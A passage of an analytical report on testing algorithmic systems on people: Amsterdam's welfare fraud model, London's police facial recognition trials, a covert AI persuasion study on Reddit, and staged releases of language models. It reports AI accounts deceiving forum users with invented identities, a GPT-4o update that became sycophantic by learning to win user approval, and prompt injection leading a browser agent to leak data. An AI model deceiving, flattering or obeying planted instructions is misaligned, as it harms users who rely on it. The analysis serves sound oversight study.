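The excess of flags is easier to explain than the bias. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. Suppose exactly half had, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application deserved investigation. If only 7% of ordinary applications deserve it, the same evidence implies a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix, because the city could have raised the threshold.

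A higher threshold might not have removed the bias, whose cause is uncertain. The correction may have been the right size for the old data but too large for the new. Suppose the original model wrongly flags 10 in 100 Dutch applicants and 13 in 100 others, and a correction lowers the second figure to 10. If the next year's non-Dutch applicants have simpler finances, the original model might wrongly flag only 10 in 100 of them, and the same correction would lower that to about eight. Dutch applicants would then be wrongly flagged more often than others, even though the model hadn't changed.

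The investigators' judgement matters too, because they decided which flags were wrong. If they found fault more readily with migrants, they would confirm more flags against migrants, and the model would seem to make more of its mistakes about Dutch people. But this would explain a reversal only if their judgement had changed since the first test.

Some of the difference may be due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and, at a rate 22% higher, about 98 of the women. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between Dutch applicants and immigrants, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial.

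Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse's tests on the real data and returned only totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences deserve little weight, but the overall pattern matched its internal reports.

### Who stopped the project

Before the pilot, the city had decided to test whether Smart Check treated applicants without bias and whether it detected problem applications better and more fairly than caseworkers. It did neither. The team was uncomfortable about continuing to test on real applicants, but some members wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

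No pilot of this size could have given that assurance. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality and parenthood produces eight groups averaging about 200 people. At the caseworkers' usual rate, about 14 people in each group would be flagged, perhaps half wrongly. With so few cases, a model could treat migrant mothers much worse than everyone else without the city being able to tell. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that correcting for nationality could leave biases of this kind. Another year of testing would have given clearer answers, but at the pilot's pace it would have subjected about 6,400 more people to a system that had just failed.

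Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions growing political pressure.

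Setting the questions in advance made the failure hard to dismiss. But the journalists mention no pass mark for either question, so the decision depended on what a politician felt able to defend. After the child care scandal, caution was easier to defend. Someone who cared more about the projected savings might have accepted a 22% gap.

The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, Smart Check would have paid for itself in about three months. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

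### What applicants knew

Unlike someone who walks past a police camera, a welfare applicant needs something from the organisation running the test. Even if officials had asked for her consent, she might have feared that refusing would look suspicious or delay the money she needed for rent.

According to the city's register entry, every application went through Smart Check, and the entry mentions no way to opt out. Under the process it describes, one official would check each flag, another would investigate if necessary, and a third would make the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. These measures were useful protections against a wrongful refusal, but an innocent applicant could still be investigated.

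The entry also presents the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists both advantages and leaves out the pilot's results.

Few people are likely to consult a register of algorithms before applying for welfare. In October 2023, after the pilot, the city's executive agreed with the local audit office that the city should tell people personally when an algorithm uses their data. In its letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive promised to include this in the design of new systems and to examine what was possible for existing ones.

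Amsterdam had already shown that it could ask welfare recipients for consent. *Lessen uit het Amsterdamse experiment met de bijstand* describes an experiment from 2018 to 2021 in which volunteers were randomly assigned to receive extra support, more freedom or neither. A fraud check is harder to make voluntary, because people with something to hide would refuse. But the city could have let applicants opt out of the model and have a caseworker check them instead.

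### The council that said no

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. After the council commented, the city used fewer characteristics and dropped age. The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

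The city took the council's advice on how to design the model but rejected its advice not to use it. De Koning thought the members were too emotional about the benefits system to ever approve. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on the city's research platform, Open Research Amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention that it wanted the experiment stopped.

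Elected politicians had little more influence. The city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it, and IJmker felt that the officials were informing members rather than asking them to vote. The pilot therefore also lacked the democratic approval that van de Poel recommends.

### Success, or a test that should not have happened?

The pilot was arguably a success. Tests on past data had made the model look fair and accurate, but during the pilot the city found the problem within months and stopped. Without a limited trial, it might have used the model on every applicant for years.

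Critics reply that the city should not have discovered the problem by testing the model on people who depend on welfare. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination. Amnesty International (2023) considers it nearly impossible to develop algorithmic systems without bias. De Zwart objects in principle to judging people by data about others' past behaviour, and suggests that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Someone wrongly identified in that search might get an unnecessary letter rather than face an investigation.

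Even someone who accepts Smart Check's aim can object to the order of its tests. The first test had exposed bias without affecting any applicant. After correcting the model, the city could have repeated that test on several months of new applications while caseworkers screened them as usual. This would probably have revealed the excess flags and the reversed bias, since neither depended on the model affecting real decisions. Only a live trial could show whether officials came to trust the model too much, but the city would not have needed to study that in a model that had already failed the repeated test.

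When the pilot stopped, applicants went back to being assessed by caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always said so.

In a 2024 letter to Amsterdam's city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink outlined a pilot to measure that bias. Officials would continue to check people who aroused suspicion and would also check others chosen at random. Random checks can show how common errors are among people nobody suspected, which the 3,400 investigations behind Smart Check could not. The city has also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it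 several times by June 2025.

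## Trials on people who were not asked: London's police cameras and a Reddit experiment

Amsterdam's welfare recipients had a council that could object on their behalf, though the city overruled it. People who walked past London's police cameras had no such council, and the Reddit users who argued with AI accounts in 2024 and 2025 did not know they were in an experiment.

### Ten trials in public places

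Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, ran ten trials between August 2016 and February 2019, at the Notting Hill Carnival, in Leicester Square and elsewhere. The watchlists held between 42 and 2,401 entries.

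Fussey and Murray (2019) studied the last six trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Fussey watched the trials from the control room and the street. The software produced 46 matches. The researchers excluded three that came before officers were ready to respond, and one repeat match.

| What happened after the match | Matches |
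|---|---|
| Officers did not believe it and stopped nobody | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but failed | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the Met attacked the findings. The headline figure of 81% inaccurate is indeed overstated, because officers confirmed eight of the 42 matches but nobody checked the identity of the people in another 20. If all 20 had been correct, 67% of the software's matches would have been right. It is unlikely that they all were, since officers had looked at 16 of them and disagreed with the software, but the true figure is unknown.

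The result for the officers is firmer. They compared the photographs before each of the 22 stops to catch the software's mistakes, but were still wrong 14 times. In the last trial, officers on the street with handheld devices often overruled the control room's decisions to leave someone alone, but never its decisions to stop someone.

Some evaluators prefer to count false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which produces a far smaller number than the share of alerts that are wrong. If 100,000 people walk past and the software gives ten false alerts and five correct ones, it has wrongly picked out 0.01% of passers-by, but two thirds of its alerts are wrong. The first figure is useful to a pedestrian wondering whether the police will stop her by mistake, and the second to an officer deciding whether to believe an alert.

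### Research and policing at the same time

The Met had planned how to measure the software's accuracy, but Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for assessing whether the cameras were useful to the police. The two aims also conflicted. Serious violence in Soho was concentrated at weekends between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., but the Met ran its trials there on a Monday and a Tuesday, from roughly 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Daylight and available staff made testing easier, but at those hours the Met could learn little about the crimes it had used to justify the trials.

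Officers also complained that publicity ruined their chances of catching anyone. Some blamed it for the single match at the second trial in Stratford, east London. In Romford, further east, the Met ended a trial early because so many officers were dealing with arrests of people who had avoided the cameras.

The Met could have done much of its accuracy testing without involving the public. It already put photographs of police staff and others involved in the trials on a separate list, to check whether the software recognised them. The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, argued in 2018 that the Met could have measured false alerts and missed matches in a simulation with volunteers. Berlin had used volunteers for its watchlist. The Met did not run a trial with a volunteer watchlist until April 2019, after the ten live trials.

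Its evaluators said this taught them little about real police work. That is a fair criticism, because volunteers have no reason to run away and officers do not have to decide whether to arrest them. But it is a reason to hold a live trial after the simulation, and the Met held the live trial first.

### Why the signs did not amount to consent

According to Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the Met said it had conducted every trial openly, with leaflets, posters and officers explaining the technology. Fussey and Murray saw officers explain it, often patiently and at length. But pedestrians usually came into the cameras' view within seconds of reaching a sign. One morning in Soho, the cameras scanned people before they reached a sign.

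Anyone who read the sign in time needed another route to avoid the cameras. In Romford they could cross the road, but in Stratford they had to take an 18-minute detour or pay to walk through the Underground station.

She also risked attracting police attention. Officers in Stratford heard at their briefing that turning back was not suspicious in itself, but also that it showed the cameras were disrupting crime. By the Soho trials, officers' instructions were to consider stopping people who seemed to avoid the cameras on purpose. On the first day in Romford, officers arrested eight people. Two of those arrests came from the van's alerts, and four were of people who had avoided the cameras, three of them for drug offences. Another man who avoided the cameras argued with officers and was fined £90 for a public order offence.

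A researcher would treat someone who walks away as having declined to take part, but a police officer may see the same person as a suspect. No wording on a sign could have resolved that conflict. The police could reply, correctly, that they have never needed a wanted man's consent to look for him, but then they need legal authority instead.

### What the Bridges judgment decided

Fussey and Murray had warned that a court might well find the Met's trials unlawful. The first ruling against such cameras concerned South Wales Police, which had twice used them in Cardiff when Edward Bridges was there. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for Bridges on three of five grounds (Deka Chambers, *Judgment in Bridges*, 2020).

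Tomlinson (2020), in *Case law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, sets out the three grounds. The use of the cameras was not "in accordance with the law", as the right to private life requires, because the rules did not make clear whom the police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. The force's assessment of the effects on people's data was inadequate. The force had also breached its duty to consider equality, because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Because of that last ground, a public body running a trial cannot wait until the trial is over to look into bias.

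The court did not ban the cameras or require the police to obtain anyone's consent. A force could comply with the ruling by writing clearer rules and checking its software properly.

### Where use, accuracy and the law stand in 2026

The Met has used the cameras in ordinary operations since 2020. It scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

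The alerts are now much more reliable. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. They gave about ten false alerts among more than three million faces in that period, but eight in ten of the false alerts involved Black people. The Met wrote in its report that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

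That reassurance depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If half had been, chance alone would put at least eight Black people among ten false alerts about 5% of the time. If a quarter had been, that would happen about once in 2,400 times. The watchlist also matters, because software is more likely to confuse two people of the same ethnic group. A list with many Black people on it can therefore produce more false alerts about Black passers-by even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, though this does not reduce the harm to an innocent person whom the police stop.

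The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software independently. With the match threshold at 0.6 or above, the software recognised 89% of the people it should have and wrongly matched 0.017% of the others, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. At that rate, three million faces would produce about 510 false alerts rather than ten. A stricter threshold or a shorter watchlist could explain the difference. But a stricter threshold makes the cameras miss more wanted people, and there is no way to tell how many from the arrest figures.

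Results have varied widely between newer pilots. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned about 470,000 faces between October 2025 and March 2026 and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a rail police trial in London scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. At Croydon's rate, it would have led to about 184 arrests. A police force therefore cannot assume that it will get Croydon's results somewhere new.

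The Met plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)). The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon compared with the previous year. But the Met had chosen Croydon partly for its high crime rate, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Crime often falls anyway in places chosen when it is unusually high. Comparing Croydon with similar town centres that had no cameras would give a better idea of the cameras' effect.

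In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's current policy. The cameras had matched one of the claimants, a Black community worker named Shaun Thompson, to a photograph of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. According to the summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security operations, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The judges found these rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. They did not rule on whether the policy was proportionate or met the equality duty, because the claimants had not challenged it on those grounds. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*,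 reported that an appeal would follow.

Ten years after the first trial, Parliament has yet to pass a law written for police facial recognition. In November 2026 the government promised one, along with independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the rules would come through a Police Reform Bill.

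The Met has begun another trial, in which 100 officers carry handheld scanners. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that officers can scan people's faces without consent. An officer with a handheld scanner deals with one person at a time, so the Met cannot argue, as it could about a crowd, that asking for consent would be impractical.

### The Reddit experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025. They wanted to find out whether AI could change people's minds, which was easy to measure because the forum's users award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. For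 some replies, the researchers had AI infer a user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts and tailor the argument accordingly.

The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. They posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others (404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). The researchers read the comments before posting them to make sure none was harmful or unethical. But a reviewer looking for harmful language would find nothing wrong with a moving account of an assault, even though the assault had never happened.

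The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards, in what they called a "disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). In April 2025 the moderators told the forum's users and complained of "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Nobody knows how many people the experiment affected, since many people read a forum without replying.

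The university's ethics committee had reviewed the study and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval, though it gave the lead researcher a warning. After Reddit said it was considering legal action, the university announced that the results would not be published and that it was investigating (404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The public therefore lost most of the knowledge that was supposed to justify deceiving the users.

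Secrecy had a scientific purpose, because people who know a machine may be arguing with them will probably be more suspicious, and propagandists do not disclose their bots. But the researchers could have learned a good deal without secrecy. The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams before, and they considered an OpenAI experiment acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum (Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*). The Zurich team could also have recruited volunteers who knew some replies would come from AI, but not which ones.

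### Who can agree on behalf of a group?

Medical researchers face a similar problem in cluster trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to different treatments. If a trial changes a village's water supply, villagers cannot easily opt out. Under the Ottawa Statement, ethical guidelines that Charles Weijer and colleagues published in 2012, researchers need permission from a "gatekeeper", someone with legitimate authority to speak for a group, when a trial may substantially affect the group's interests. They should also consult the group.

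That permission does not replace individual consent. An ethics committee can waive individual consent only if the research would otherwise be infeasible and poses no more than minimal risk. The forum's moderators were plausible gatekeepers, and they would probably have refused. In London, it is unclear who the gatekeeper would have been. The owner of a shopping centre can let the police in but cannot consent for the shoppers. A waiver would also have been hard to justify, because being stopped by the police by mistake is more than a minimal risk.

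Another option is to give notice and let people opt out. The forum could have announced a study and left out the posts of anyone who objected. In a street, the police could mark out a route without cameras. This would work for measuring accuracy, as long as volunteers on the watchlist took the route with cameras, but not for catching wanted people, who would avoid it. The exception for police in the EU's AI Act reflects the same difficulty.

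Van de Poel's sixteen conditions are more useful for experiments that nobody can easily avoid, such as robotaxis on public roads, because they do not depend on each person's consent. They draw on four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them fairly. The table applies five of the conditions.

| Condition | London trials | Reddit experiment |
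|---|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to gain the knowledge | Volunteers could have tested accuracy first | Archived posts or volunteers could have answered part of the question |
| People know about the experiment | Partly, from signs and leaflets | Only afterwards |
| A democratically legitimate body approves it | No, the Met relied on general powers | No |
| People can influence the experiment | Very little | No |
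| People can withdraw | Sometimes, at the risk of a police stop | No |

The first failure is the hardest to excuse, since the organisers could have avoided it without asking the public. Democratic approval would not have settled everything. The government's consultation found strong support for facial recognition, but most supporters are unlikely to be among the people the cameras wrongly pick out.

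### Do strict consent rules favour untested policies?

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Michelle Meyer and colleagues make a serious case against demanding too much of trials. In one example, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist, and could either print it on the doctors' badges or hang it on the wall. People tended to find either policy acceptable for every patient, but many objected if the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better.

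Across 16 studies with 5,873 people, Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in topics from healthcare to self-driving cars. It held among professionals in the relevant fields, and when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other. If managers need consent to compare two policies but not to impose one, they have a reason to impose one, which exposes patients to the same risks without showing whether it was the better choice.

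Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments in themselves. In *Critical Condition* (2020), Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people rated a company's experiment no worse than the least acceptable policy it tested. If they are right, organisers who meet resistance should first check whether people object to one of the policies being tested.

Meyer and colleagues' argument is convincing for the checklist, because both versions are acceptable. It is much weaker when the new policy is risky. Suppose a new system harms 1 person in 100 and the existing one harms nobody. Testing it on 1,000 people harms about ten of them, and imposing it on a million harms about 10,000. The trial is far better than the rollout, but keeping the existing system is better than either. Organisers may not know the risk in advance, which is a good reason to start with simulations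 and volunteers.

Meyer and colleagues' argument does not cover the Reddit experiment, because hardly anyone would accept a policy of letting AI accounts pose as assault survivors throughout the forum. It also gives little support to the London trials, because the Met did not compare streets with cameras to streets without them. The Met therefore exposed the public without gaining the kind of knowledge that Meyer and colleagues want to protect.

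Their argument better supports stricter requirements for rollouts than looser ones for trials. A police force that needs approval to test cameras in one town should need at least as much approval to install them in twenty. Once approved, it could randomly choose ten of the twenty towns, install cameras there first, and compare crime, arrests and mistaken stops between the two groups of towns before installing any more.

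## Staged release of language models and agents

An AI company can usually release a language model when it chooses, whereas a police force needs legal authority to scan faces in the street. The company also decides whether to release the model in stages and which results would stop the release. OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote believable paragraphs.

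### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It first released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion in the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November.

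Between releases, OpenAI studied the risks of each model size, watched for misuse and gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they also hoped the delay would give people time to become more sceptical of what they read.

These stages limited what the model could do, but not how many people could use it. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not take it back, so after a bad result it could only withhold the next one.

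Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. It had been more cautious after an earlier Cornell result, in which 72% of readers in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples. Comparing each version only with the one before it can make every step look small, even if the previous version could already deceive most readers.

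Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low to rely on the detector alone. If GPT-2 wrote 10 of the 1,000 posts on a forum, and the detector misjudged 5% of both human and GPT-2 posts, it would correctly flag nine or ten of GPT-2's posts and wrongly flag about 50 written by people.

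OpenAI also found people discussing misuse in public forums, but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. Its staff could not see what people did with downloaded copies, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals were difficult to monitor. The staged release therefore provided decent evidence that amateurs were not openly misusing GPT-2 on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about anybody else.

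OpenAI explained its May decision by listing the factors it had considered, and did not give a threshold that the model had to meet. One factor was how soon other groups could build something similar. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Withholding the full model therefore protected the public less over time. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

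The digital rights group EFF had criticised the original announcement, arguing that it was risky to hint at dangers without evidence. According to MIT Technology Review, however, OpenAI concluded that both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

### Iterative deployment and its critics

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the model on its own servers, where customers could use it but not copy it. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said it did this partly because sales would help pay for research and partly because it could change people's access if they misused the model.

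The submission argues for "iterative deployment", in which a company gradually gives people more capable systems, learns from how they use them and lets society adjust. Real users do things that testers fail to anticipate, as Microsoft discovered when people on Twitter provoked its chatbot Tay into posting abuse. In a more serious example from OpenAI, the company worked with Microsoft to find hackers linked to governments who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations, and disrupted their work. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running their own copies of the models.

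That is good evidence for keeping a model on the company's servers but weaker evidence for releasing it in stages, since OpenAI could have caught the same hackers after giving everyone access on the first day. The claim about society adjusting is harder to check, because a company would first have to define adjustment. A company that counts only its users would not know, for example, that a school had adjusted by redesigning its exams.

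Critics object that iterative deployment turns users into test subjects. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, people using a chatbot may not know that the company has changed the model or is comparing two versions. They can at least stop using it, but that doesn't protect someone who receives a fraudulent email that the model helped to write.

The critics also say that competition determines how quickly companies release their systems. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and rivals may not wait that long. Even a company that wants to go slowly can lose control of the schedule. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the model itself, but somebody leaked it 12 days later.

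GPT-2's history supports this objection, because rivals' progress influenced OpenAI's decision to continue. OpenAI now accepts part of the argument. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading companies to act collectively, and for governments to change the companies' incentives, so that safety keeps up with capability. A company that lengthens its stages alone risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't.

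### The GPT-4o update: a common failure that nobody measured

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. It replied with lines that celebrated hunger.

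The model had passed several kinds of review, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out:

| Review | What it looked at | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |
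| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | The update went ahead |
| Small-scale user comparison | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. It did test for hallucination and deception, though mostly to track overall progress rather than to block a launch.

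The expert testers had not been looking for sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers from tests and users over the testers' impression that something was wrong, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user comparison was particularly unlikely to reveal the problem. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on a mixture of signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably encouraged flattery. The user comparison relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

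OpenAI's early assessment was that the failure came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. The changes made better use of feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and recent data. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and testing each change by itself could not have shown this.

More users would not have helped, because the comparison was measuring the wrong thing. Even a million thumbs up would show only that people had enjoyed the conversation. But if 1 reply in 20 was clearly sycophantic, someone checking 59 randomly chosen replies for sycophancy would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

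OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company noticed the failure and reversed the update within days, but by then it had reached everyone. If the company had limited the update to 1% of users that weekend, about 5 million weekly users would have been exposed rather than 500 million. Complaints from that smaller group would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, because it was obvious to ordinary users after a few days with the model.

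OpenAI also did not tell users about the change in advance, as it expected the change to be subtle. Somebody who asked ChatGPT that week whether to leave a job could not have known that the model had become more inclined to agree. The company said it had only recently recognised how many people sought deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, which means the risk of an existing fault had grown as people found new uses for the product.

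After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user comparison looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, announce updates and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. Volunteers would know they were taking part, which is an improvement. But they may be less likely than other users to rely on ChatGPT in a personal crisis, so their experience would not replace a direct test for sycophancy.

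Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a computer outage. The second explanation is useful to other companies because it covers which checks failed as well as what went wrong with the model.

### Claude for Chrome: a pilot with a danger in mind

In August 2025, Anthropic started a pilot of Claude for Chrome, which lets its model Claude act in a person's web browser, with 1,000 users. Anthropic wanted to learn about malicious web content. A web page or email can contain instructions that trick an AI agent into doing something its user never asked for. An agent that can open someone's email might delete messages or send private information to a stranger.

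OpenAI had asked its small group which version of GPT-4o they liked. Anthropic started with a specific way its product could fail, which user approval measures poorly. A user may be delighted with an agent that booked her a flight and not realise that it also followed a hidden instruction.

A pilot with 1,000 users can miss rare attacks. If each user has a 1 in 5,000 chance of meeting a malicious page during the pilot, there is an 82% chance that none of them does. Anthropic could learn from the pilot which websites people visit and which permissions they grant, but it would still need to hire attackers to find out how well the agent resists attacks.

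The pilot's small size also does not fully protect outsiders. If a malicious page causes an agent to send a fraudulent email to everyone in a user's address book, one participant can expose hundreds of people who never agreed to take part.

### Selected defenders before everyone else

By 2026, models' ability to find security flaws had become a reason to control who got early access, as well as how many people did. A model that finds a flaw in hospital software can help the manufacturer fix it or help a criminal use it. If defenders get the model first, they can repair some flaws before attackers look for them. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" and says this advantage may be temporary.

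The idea resembles a custom among security researchers, who often tell a software company about a flaw and wait before publishing it. In its 2024 submission, OpenAI had suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models for the same reason.

OpenAI now has two programmes of this kind. Daybreak gives advanced cyber abilities to vetted defenders, and Rosalind does the same for life science researchers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

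A stage like this can produce a useful count of the flaws that defenders found and fixed, but it is much less informative about misuse. The check exists to keep criminals out, so OpenAI learns little from a stage without misuse about what criminals will do once they have access. Drug trials that exclude frail patients have a similar weakness.

Finding a flaw also doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it. If defenders find 100 serious flaws in a month and software companies fix 30, the other 70 remain open to any attacker who gets a comparable model. Tying each wider release to the number of serious flaws still open would therefore protect outsiders better than a fixed waiting period.

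It also matters who chooses the defenders. A company may favour its existing customers, and a small hospital is less likely than a large bank to know whom to ask. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. That would bring in a wider range of uses, and early users would have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something embarrassing. A board would be slower than the company, but it would need to choose the defenders only once per programme and could do so before the model is ready.

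OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the precautions a developer can take before a wider release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that the company thought Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required new monitoring, which raises an alert within about 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and uses roughly 20% more computing power.

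OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person directing each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards.

OpenAI was changing its release rules at the same time. In 2024 it had written that it would not release a model with a "High" or "Critical" level of risk, or even train a "Critical" one, unless safeguards reduced the risk to "Medium". In August 2026 it said it was rewriting this framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. That may well be true, but a company that rewrites its release conditions while a model is awaiting release should publish the old and new conditions side by side, so that outsiders can see whether the model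 would have met both.

### Harm to outsiders before any release

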